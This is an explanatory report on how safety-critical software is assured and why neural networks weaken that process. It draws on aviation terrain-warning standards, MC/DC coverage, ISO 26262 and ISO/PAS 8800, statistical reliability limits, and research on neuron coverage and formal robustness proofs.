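# Assuring the safety of neural networks and what their human operators need to understand

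## How safety-critical software is assured and what is left to its operators

Safety assurance means showing, before a system enters service and while it is in use, that it is acceptably safe for a stated purpose. For conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, other engineers check the human-readable code against those requirements, and tests show whether the finished program meets them. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on examples. Because nobody writes this behaviour down, much of the usual method has nothing to start from, and more of the burden falls on the operator. In this report, "operator" means the pilot, driver, controller or clinician who uses or supervises the system while it works, not the company that runs it.

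It is easier to see what goes missing after looking at a case where the conventional method works well. Civil aviation is the usual example, and Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* uses it as the model because of the industry's safety record.

### One warning, from hazard to test

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle without noticing in time, which the industry calls controlled flight into terrain. Before 1975 the world's commercial jets averaged about eight such accidents a year, according to *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning* (2000), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States. The rate fell sharply after airlines fitted the ground proximity warning system, a computer that alerts the crew by voice and light when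 the aircraft is too low for what it is doing.

Such a computer can itself fail, so engineers begin by working out what each kind of failure would do. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, sorts failures by their effect into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), the FAA's minimum standard for this equipment, applies these classes to terrain warnings on airliners. False warnings and misleading displays count as major failures. Losing the function leaves the aircraft equally unprotected whether or not the crew is alerted to the loss, but it counts as major if they are not alerted and only minor if they are.

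The requirement comes next, and Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes one alert precisely enough to serve as an example. When the landing gear and flaps are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet above the ground and slower than 190 knots, the computer must light the caution lights and say "too low gear". At higher speeds the words change to "too low terrain", and the triggering height rises from 500 feet at 190 knots to 1,000 feet at 250 knots. This is a specification in the strict sense because an engineer can judge the output right or wrong for any combination of height, speed, gear and flaps. For example, the output is wrong if the computer gives no alert at 400 feet and 170 knots with the gear and flaps up.

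Goodloe defines correctness in general terms, using ψ for the starting conditions and φ for the required result. The software is correct if, whenever ψ is true and the program runs, it finishes in a state where φ is true. Here ψ is "gear and flaps up, height under 500 feet, speed under 190 knots" and φ is "lights on, words spoken".

Designers then break the requirement into smaller ones that specify which altimeter supplies the height, how often the program reads it, and what happens if the reading disappears. A programmer turns these into code, the main part of which might be a single line, "if height is under 500 and speed is under 190 and gear is up and flaps are up, sound the alert". Under conservative coding rules, aviation programmers avoid recursion (a routine that calls itself) and do not let the program allocate new memory while it runs, because both make its use of resources hard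 to bound. Reviewers compare each layer with the one above it. Testers write their tests from the requirement. The alert should sound at 499 feet but not at 501, and a nonsensical altimeter reading should not crash the program.

Engineers can test simple equipment in roughly every possible situation, but the FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex, connected systems as impossible or impractical. Failure statistics do not help much either. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not carry over to software. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas a programming mistake is present from the start and has an effect whenever an input triggers it. Aviation therefore relies on what the FAA calls development assurance, planned work that gives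 adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. For software the main reference is DO-178C, an industry document that the FAA recognises in *AC 20-115D*. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been satisfied.

### Traceability, coverage and assurance levels

This process relies on two kinds of bookkeeping. One is traceability, the documented links between each requirement and the design, code and tests that meet it. An auditor can follow these links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. The unrequested code can be more worrying. Suppose a programmer left in a shortcut that silences the gear alert during a maintenance check. Because no requirement mentions the shortcut, tests written from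 the requirements may never run it.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised, catches this kind of leftover. Engineers first run the tests they wrote from the requirements, and only then look for code those tests never reached, which they explain or remove. Hayhurst and colleagues object to the phrase "MC/DC testing" because coverage measures tests and is not a way of making them.

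MC/DC, short for modified condition/decision coverage, is the strictest such measure required in aviation. Another Honeywell alert gives a small example. When an aircraft on approach stays too close to rising ground, the computer says "pull up" if the gear is not set for landing or the flaps are not. If both are set, it repeats "terrain" instead. If A stands for "gear not set" and B for "flaps not set", the decision is "A or B", which Hayhurst and colleagues also use to compare the measures.

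| Test | A: gear not set | B: flaps not set | "Pull up"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | yes |
| 3 | false | false | no |

The outcome changes between tests 1 and 3, where only the gear differs, and between tests 2 and 3, where only the flaps differ. This shows that each condition can alter the decision by itself, as MC/DC requires. Weaker measures can miss mistakes. Decision coverage requires only that the decision come out both ways, so tests 1 and 3 would be enough, and a programmer who had forgotten the flaps would pass. A somewhat stronger measure also requires each condition to take both values. Two tests can satisfy it, one with both conditions true and one with both false, but they would not reveal that someone had typed "and" instead of "or".

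Testing every combination of true and false conditions would be more thorough, but a decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations. MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

How much of this work a developer must do depends on how severe a failure would be. DO-178C has five software levels, A to E, which match the five classes of severity. The probabilities below are the FAA's guideline limits for the failure as a whole, and the coverage column follows Hayhurst and colleagues.

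| Worst effect of failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Software level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less | A | every statement, every decision outcome, MC/DC |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 1 in 10 million or less | B | every statement, every decision outcome |
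| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C | every statement |
| Minor: a slight loss of margin or rise in workload | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D | none |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | none |

The terrain warning software is level C because its worst failure is major. Its tests must execute every statement, but its makers do not have to show MC/DC. Flight-control software that could by itself cause a crash would be level A. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic one, regardless of its calculated probability.

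None of this proves that the requirement was good. A warning at 500 feet could come too late for the crew to save a particular aircraft, even if the code traced perfectly to the requirement and passed every test.

### Where the operator comes in

The warning computer alerts the pilot, who must then act, so the safety of the whole system depends on a person whom nobody can test to MC/DC. Regulators therefore certify the hardware and software and license the human. According to Goodloe, a licence usually requires more than passing an examination. There is often a minimum age and an apprenticeship, sometimes lasting years, in which candidates who cannot cope with critical and chaotic situations drop out. The FAA's *Terrain awareness and warning system* (2000), the airline rule on this equipment, also requires the flight manual to contain procedures for the proper crew reaction to each audio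 and visual warning.

Designers may count on that reaction in their safety analysis, but the FAA expects them to verify that the system gives the indication in all the relevant conditions, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists help to judge this, with simulator or flight tests for the difficult cases. The warning must also come while the aircraft and the crew can still prevent the accident.

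The same guidance that sets limits of one in a billion for machinery states that putting numbers on the probability of crew error is not currently feasible. Instead, the analysis may assume that the crew will successfully take corrective action if the indication is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Otherwise, the designers must change the task or the system.

At least some data support the assumption for terrain warnings. In a database of alerts that the Flight Safety Foundation reported on, the most common response time to several types of alert, including low-altitude ones, was two seconds, measured from the alert until the nose had risen by more than 1.4 degrees. The analyst had expected pilots to react much faster to "pull up" than to milder words, but they did not. A safety argument must also cover the slower responses, which the most common time does not describe. Responding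 to a terrain warning is easier than working out whether a system's answer is wrong, because the warning has one meaning and one trained response.

### The safety case

Many industries bring together the hazard analysis, test results and assumptions about people in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) ties the argument to a given application and environment, so a safety case for a warning system on airliners does not automatically hold for the same system on a helicopter. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the practice grew out of disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Industries that now use it include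 rail, nuclear power, medicine and defence.

The top-level claim in a safety case for the gear warning might be that crews learn of a gear-up approach in time to correct it. That claim would rest on narrower ones: the 500-foot threshold leaves enough time, the software meets its requirement, the sensors rarely fail silently, and crews recognise the words and respond. Test and coverage reports support the second of these but not the fourth, which needs training records, simulator trials and response times. Fang and Johnson (2019), in *Three Reasons Why*, add that assurance is also a relationship between the person making the argument and the person who must be persuaded. That relationship is easy to overlook when both share a standard and know what good evidence looks like.

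Vehicle regulators have recently moved towards this form of argument. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It centres on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The management system must be audited and cover the whole life cycle of the automated driving system (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report carried by GlobalAutoRegs. Users must also receive clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits lie, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

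### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Some functions resist the conventional treatment from the first step, because nobody can write the requirement in a form that leads to code. Fang and Johnson compare two kinds of self-moving vehicle. The older kind follows preplanned paths, away from people, and senses something simple such as a magnetic strip. What the sensor reports is the very thing the designers care about, give or take an error:

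sensed value + sensor error = true state

Engineers can test the sensor, put a bound on the error and pass the vehicle's safety requirement down to it. The newer kind moves among people and has to recognise them. No sensor detects "a person". A camera delivers red, green and blue values, and some further processing step F must turn those into an answer:

F(camera image) + processing error = true state

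Developers struggle to write F by hand, so they let machine learning approximate it.

In the most common method, supervised learning, engineers start with a large collection of images that people have labelled "person" or "no person". Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a simple rule such as "if the sum is negative, pass on zero". The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a score, say between 0 and 1. At first the weights are more or less arbitrary, and so is the score. Suppose an image shows a person and the network scores it 0.3. A formula called the loss turns the gap between 0.3 and 1 into a measure of error. The training program uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce that error, then adjusts all the weights slightly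 to match. It repeats this across the whole collection until the scores agree well with the labels. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training to check afterwards whether the network also scores new images correctly.

The engineers choose the examples, the labels, the number and arrangement of the units, the loss, and settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. These choices and the weights' starting values determine the trained weights, which determine what the network does. Goodloe summarizes this as "the data is the algorithm".

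It helps to distinguish a neural network's implementation from its learned behaviour. The program that runs a trained network is ordinary code, largely loops of multiplication and addition, so engineers can write requirements for it, trace them, review the code and measure its coverage. But the same program loaded with different weights might recognise birds instead of people, and these checks would not reveal the difference. Anyone with access to the stored weights can print them out, but no line of the printout corresponds to "a child in a raincoat counts as a person".

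EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group working on machine learning in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That description is loose for a network whose weights are frozen before release, because the same image will normally get the same score each time. The score for an image that nobody has tried is hard to predict, however. Systems that go on learning in service differ because their behaviour can change after approval. The group lists its planned standard for machine learning, ED-324, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

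No collection of examples covers every situation, so anyone approving a learned system needs to know the conditions it is designed for. These stated conditions, such as weather, light, place and traffic, form its operational design domain. The term is common in automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists such domains among the matters that the new UN rules cover. The operating envelope in an aircraft's flight manual is an older, related concept. Terrain warnings can be made to stop automatically outside their domain. The FAA wants the functions that depend on the aircraft's position data to switch off, and the crew to be notified, when those data become too inaccurate. A computer can detect this by comparing position error with a limit, but there may be no comparable number for "too dark to recognise people reliably", so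 the operator may have to notice when that happens.

Which conventional assurance methods still give good evidence when a system's behaviour is learned rather than programmed? Where they do not, what must operators understand about the system to compensate?

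## What conventional assurance assumes and where neural networks break it

Every check on the gear warning traces back to one sentence about height, speed, gear and flaps. Goodloe, who works at NASA, calls a requirement this precise an "actionable specification". In his 2022 paper, he argues that conventional assurance depends on having one, and that nobody knows how to write one for many of the jobs people most want neural networks to do.

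### The missing specification

Goodloe's example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, in this case pictures of birds. Its developers may have many gigabytes of labelled photographs, but they would struggle to write a sentence that separates a hummingbird from a cardinal in every possible photograph. "Small, with a long thin bill" is enough for a person, who can already recognise a bill from below, in shadow or behind a leaf, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to start from the red, green and blue values of several million pixels.

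The labelled photographs are an incomplete specification because they give the right answer only for photographs in the collection, and in use the network must classify new ones. The 500-foot rule, by contrast, also covers flights that no tester has tried.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried to define a pedestrian as closely as they could. Their sufficient condition, which guarantees the label, is to be an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Almost anything that fits is a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair who is missing an arm and whose head is hidden behind something does not fit. Their necessary condition, which every pedestrian must meet, is to be less than 8 feet tall. This excludes lamp posts but not dustbins. Neither condition determines whether the wheelchair user or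 the dustbin is a pedestrian, and a car has to tell them apart. The definition also has what they call a grounding problem. It mentions legs, arms and heads, so a program that starts from pixels would need a specification of a leg, which is no easier to write than one of a pedestrian.

Goodloe then traces the consequences for the usual methods. A tester needs an oracle, an independent way of knowing the right answer. For the gear warning, the requirement is the oracle. For a pedestrian detector, the tester has only the labelled images that the developers kept out of training. If the network gets 9,920 of 10,000 right, that supports at best a statistical argument about other images, because nothing defines how the network should respond to them. Nor can anyone show that the network has no unintended behaviour. An auditor finds the programmer's leftover maintenance shortcut by looking for code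 that no requirement calls for, but this check doesn't work on a network because its individual weights don't correspond to requirements.

Mathematical proof runs into the same trouble. For a network that computes y = f(x), engineers would like to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in the domain D, if y = f(x), then φ(x, y)

Here φ is the required relation between input and output. If φ is to mean "the output is 'pedestrian' exactly when the image shows one", somebody must first define what it is for an image to show one. Researchers therefore tend to prove properties that they can write down, above all local robustness. This requires a network N to give the same label to every image x that differs from a chosen image x₀ by no more than a small amount δ:

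‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

This property is useful because changes too small for people to see are known to flip a network's answer. But if the network has mislabelled x₀, the proof establishes only that it mislabels all the neighbouring images too. Goodloe thinks many research groups verify this property because few others are available.

A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the system in use, also needs a standard to check against. It can check that a drone has stayed inside a permitted area because the boundary is a list of coordinates, but to check a classifier's report of a Persian cat, it would have to recognise Persian cats itself. Goodloe does not expect explanations to solve this problem either. A recording of the network's inputs and internal states would help investigators after an accident, and technical detail helps developers find faults, but he does not see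 how either improves assurance beforehand. In 2022 he judged the explanations then available to users too technical for non-experts.

Kroll and Berzins (2022) make the same point in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, when they ask, "Without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Conventional engineers start from a stated rule and deduce what the software should do in each case. The developers of a learned system instead choose data and a training objective, and the rule emerges from training.

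### A car standard, method by method

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how much of the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles still applies to neural networks. Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists techniques for designing, checking and testing programs. It recommends more of them as the risk rises through four levels, from A (lowest) to D (highest), the reverse of the aviation lettering.

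They counted 75 techniques, of which 34 apply to a single unit of software and the rest to the architecture that joins the units. They assessed the 34 because they assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside a unit and would program the architecture in the ordinary way. About 40 per cent of the 34, or 13 or 14 techniques, did not apply at all. Others applied unchanged, mostly because the tester never looks inside the program, and some would work after adaptation. Salay and Czarnecki returned to the standard a year later and gave reasons for individual methods, some of which appear below.

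| Method in ISO 26262 | Usable on a neural network? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Interface tests, resource-use tests | Yes | The tester needs only the running program |
| Fault injection | Yes, in a different form | Engineers can alter weights at random |
| Tests based on requirements | In part | They reach only as far as the partial requirements |
| Formal proof | In part | Someone must first write down the property |
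| Walk-through and inspection | Not as things stand | A person has to be able to read the model |
| Comparing a design model with the code | No | A trained network has no separate design model |
| Rules on variable names, pointers and jumps | No | They guide people who write code |

Some of these losses hardly matter. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two things exists to help reviewers spot mistakes. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state such aims and let developers of learned systems meet them in other ways. Losing inspection and tests that cover the whole requirement is more serious.

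The 2018 study separates two causes, the missing specification and the unreadable trained model. Salay and Czarnecki took the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it, and calculated what share would remain usable. With a readable program but no specification, about half of both verification and testing remains. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97 per cent of testing remains but only 26 per cent of verification. They give no score for a system with both problems, such as a neural network that looks for pedestrians. Its share cannot exceed the lower of the two figures for each type of method, so at most about a quarter of the verification and half of the testing would remain. The scores reflect the two researchers' judgement about which methods apply and do not measure how many dangerous faults each method would have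 caught.

Part 6 of the standard also treats every failure on a known input as serious and requires engineers to assess it, because a programmer who knows about a mistake can remove it. A detector with 80 wrong answers in 10,000 has 80 such failures, but its developers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can retrain it, but training can produce quite different weights even on the same data, which makes earlier safety evidence hard to reuse. A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If most of the pedestrians in the test images were on zebra crossings, the network might be responding to the stripes. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to establish why a test passed or failed, and they admit that this requires some ability to interpret the model.

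Their main remedy is to use machine learning only where there is no alternative. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and engineers can meet it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary code. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to stop. It is not enough when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must choose between them. For functions that do need learning, they propose that developers set requirements for the data and write the strongest partial specification they can, for example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, or that the label stays the same with or without snow. These partial rules are rough, and the 2017 paper put the height limit at 9 feet instead of 8.

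### What later standards have added

Standards bodies have since moved in this direction. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 26262. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the learned part from the functions and safety duties that the vehicle's designers have assigned to it, a definition of the inputs it may receive, a list of desirable properties, an analysis of how it could fail, and shortcomings found in operation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says this shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tools.

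ISO/PAS 8800 does not explain how to turn an acceptable level of risk on the road into requirements for the neural network. A public authority might accept a certain number of deaths per billion kilometres, but that doesn't establish what share of pedestrians the network may miss at 30 metres, or in how many consecutive images. The standard assumes that such questions have already been answered. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that nobody has answered them for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *What's Really Different with AI?*, noting that the standard requires traceability between road risk and network requirements without giving a method for achieving it.

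Nolte and colleagues also dispute how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. An automated car operates in an open world, where its developers cannot foresee every situation even if they write all the code by hand. Nolte and colleagues are right that a requirement such as "behave safely in traffic" was incomplete before anyone trained a network. They accept, however, that some problems are specific to learned systems, such as whether the data set is adequate and whether anyone can understand the model. A hand-written pedestrian detector would probably perform worse, but a reviewer could find out why it missed a pedestrian.

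Aviation regulators now describe the problem in similar terms. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, presented to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote of systems that learn from data: "Behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". It asks applicants for other evidence, including how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data represent the intended conditions, how the model performs within its declared operational domain and how declining performance will be detected in service. EASA also says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, so the new evidence must meet the old target, although most of it is based on performance on samples.

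### How far testing alone can go

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large enough to push this chance below 5 per cent, n clean hours would be a surprise, so a tester who has seen them can rule out any such p with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p, or p ≈ 3/n

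After 3,000 hours without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 per hour. The table below applies this to the FAA's guideline limits.

| Allowed failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running day and night | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (minor) | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
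| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Testing alone could support a claim about the terrain warning computer, whose worst failure is major, but not about flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated only the expected wait for a single failure, which was 1.14 million years with one copy of the system under test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten copies.

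Running tests faster than real time helps when inputs are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, and a camera produces images at least that fast. At ten images a second, 3 billion hours amount to about 100 trillion images. Each test also needs a known correct answer. For the gear warning, a second computer could work it out from the requirement, but a pedestrian detector needs people to label the images or a simulator whose images are close enough to real ones.

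Developers also cannot establish ultra-high dependability by fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Developers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults take longer and longer to find. A repair may also introduce a fault, so testers need another long run without failures to trust it. The same caution would apply each time developers retrain a network.

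Engineers could instead install two detectors, so that the system misses a pedestrian only when both do, but they cannot rely on multiplying the two miss rates to get the combined rate. If each detector missed one pedestrian in 10,000, multiplying would give one in 100 million, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and a pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for any camera system to detect. Salay and colleagues still recommend redundant recognisers, because a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

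### How conventional software gets round the limit

Both 1993 papers are about ordinary software, but the same arithmetic applies to trained programs. Requiring one in a billion is reasonable, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

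Aviation software is approved without a demonstration that it meets its target failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes an aviation software standard as giving no guidance on predicting failure rates, because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence. Developers instead produce the requirements, traces, reviews and coverage reports of DO-178C. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that finding and removing faults raises the probability that a program has no faults at all, which they call the probability of perfection. It does not show that the program fails once in a billion hours rather than once in a million.

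A faultless program never fails, so an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous mistake is also at least 95 per cent sure that its failure rate is below one in a billion, without any testing. An assessor can be that confident about a short program with a clear requirement if several people have checked it line by line. But a detector that has just mislabelled 80 test images is known to be imperfect, so the assessor has to argue from how often it fails, and the 3/n rule applies in full.

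The conventional argument has weaknesses of its own. Littlewood and Strigini complain that there is little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices work, and that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. The best support for these practices is aviation's safety record. Natan Levy and Gadi Perl (2026), citing the computer scientist John Rushby (2011), write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. This record leaves out crashes caused by software that correctly carried out a bad requirement, and it cannot show which of the many practices made the difference. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini still describes costly analyses in support of extremely low accident rates as "so often wrong".

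### Statistical certificates

If a network has to be judged on how often it fails, better statistics might reduce the testing needed. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Bayesian method, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires prior beliefs about every possible failure rate, and people may guess too optimistically where they have no firm belief. Zhao and colleagues ask for only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, then assume the worst about the rest.

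Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system is perfect, and assigns the other 10 per cent to whichever failure rates give the most pessimistic result. After a million uses without a failure, the expected chance of failure on the next use is at most about 4 in 100 million. The 3/n rule alone would give a limit of 3 in a million. This method therefore depends heavily on prior evidence, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues look for it in how developers chose the data, designed the network and trained it. They also recognise that training cannot remove the error that arises when people disagree about the correct label.

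Everything then depends on what the tests contained. Zhao and colleagues define the error rate of a network as follows:

error rate = sum over all inputs x of (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability that x arises in use)

Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 per cent of daytime images and 20 per cent of night-time ones. If 5 per cent of its images are taken at night, its error rate is about 2 per cent. If its owner moves it to a delivery van that does 40 per cent of its work at night, the rate rises to 8.6 per cent, although the network's weights have not changed. Zhao and colleagues assume that the mix of inputs is fixed and that each use is independent of the next, and they list justifying these assumptions among the open problems. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned in 1993 that testers of conventional programs could not use reliability measured in one environment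 to predict reliability in another.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which a public authority would fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, that a network must tolerate. The developer would then use two existing statistical tools to show compliance. The first, RoMA, makes many slightly disturbed copies of an image that the network classifies correctly and, for each copy, records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would produce a wrong answer. The second, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

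The separation of roles is attractive because it obliges someone to state publicly how much risk is acceptable, but the numbers are harder to believe. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, though their tools estimate a probability per image rather than per hour. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, but they do not give the result. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if no disturbance ever produces an error. The bell curve is meant to account for failures too rare to appear in the samples, but its accuracy at such extremes is unknown. In one check on a language model, where the scores did not follow the curve, the estimate was 94.44 per cent and the true figure was 94.61. Levy and Perl consider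 this close agreement, and for most purposes it is, but the gap is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

The tools also start with images that the network already gets right. They measure how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, so they don't count the pedestrians whom the network would have missed even on a clear day. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certified rate no longer holds once conditions in use differ materially from those in the tests. They suggest that a monitor could detect the change and bring the vehicle to a safe state. That would work for a condition with a measurable boundary, such as temperature, but designers of a monitor for "unlike anything in the test images" would face Goodloe's problem again.

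### Licensed people and specified functions

The state licenses people to drive after a short test, without specifying what a pedestrian is. Goodloe reports several proposals to license learned components in the same way when they take over a human task. He replies that the minimum age and the apprenticeship are there to ensure maturity and steadiness under pressure, qualities that nobody understands well enough to test for in a machine. The examiner also relies on what people have in common, such as that someone who stops for a woman in a red coat will stop for her in a blue one. The examiner cannot assume this of a network, because a change too small for a person to see may alter its answer.

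The objection is right that nobody holds people to one failure in a billion hours. A machine that replaces a person who makes frequent mistakes might save lives even if it met a much lower standard, and Littlewood and Strigini gave robotic surgery as a possible case in 1993. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics requires, and asks whether software must be that reliable. Testing would be practical for a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, though testers would still have to show that the tests resembled real use.

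A different objection is that some learned functions do have a specification. Developers sometimes use a network because it is faster or smaller than a program they already know how to write. Goodloe mentions fuel management in aircraft, and collision avoidance is another case. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a learned function that estimates the charge left in a car battery. Engineers can measure the true charge in a laboratory and specify how far the estimate may differ from it. Goodloe advises building systems of this kind first. For perception, he hopes that mathematical research on the shape of large data sets will one day yield properties that a network trained on them should satisfy.

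Designers can also specify a boundary for the behaviour of a function that has no specification. For example, a programmed controller might block any steering command from the network that would take a vehicle off the road. Kroll and Berzins see promise in this because engineers can then claim that any behaviour inside the boundary is safe, but they warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to check and may not stay true. This boundary also would not prevent the vehicle from hitting a pedestrian on the road, where the vehicle is allowed to be.

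Even a complete specification restores only part of the conventional method. In Salay and Czarnecki's scores, a function with a specification but an unreadable model keeps almost all of its testing and loses three quarters of its verification. Testers can judge only the outputs they see, and reviewers cannot read the weights to find out what the network does in untested cases. For the most critical functions, that leaves mathematical proof, and the specification at least defines what has to be proved.

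## Laboratory tests of coverage measures and formal proof on neural networks

Researchers have adapted two conventional methods, structural coverage and mathematical proof, to neural networks and tested how well they work. A network with only two units is enough to show the main difficulty with each. Its units apply a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

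ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds the results:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −3 they give 0 and 3, so y is 3 again. The network outputs the absolute value of x.

### Counting active units

Suppose a tester tries x = 1 and then x = −1. The first test activates one unit and the second activates the other, and y is 1 both times. Every unit has now been active. But y is 0 at x = 0 and 100 at x = 100, and a tester with no other information might conclude from these two tests that it is always 1.

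In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. They wanted it to replace code coverage, which is almost worthless for neural networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all their networks but activated at most 34 per cent of the units in any network.

They also built a search program and ran it on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and detecting malware. The program had no specification to test against, so it compared several networks trained for the same job. If they disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. The program altered each input step by step to increase both the disagreement and the number of active units, and found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, into the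 guardrail, when the program darkened the image slightly.

Those errors were real, but the experiment could not show that coverage had helped to find them, because the program was also searching for disagreement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. By then other researchers had proposed finer measures, which divide each unit's range of outputs into many sections and count how many the tests reach. Li and colleagues found that images deliberately altered to fool the network are spread throughout this divided space, while natural images are very sparse in it. A search for misleading images will therefore succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it raises coverage. With natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed. The paper was short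 and its experiments were preliminary.

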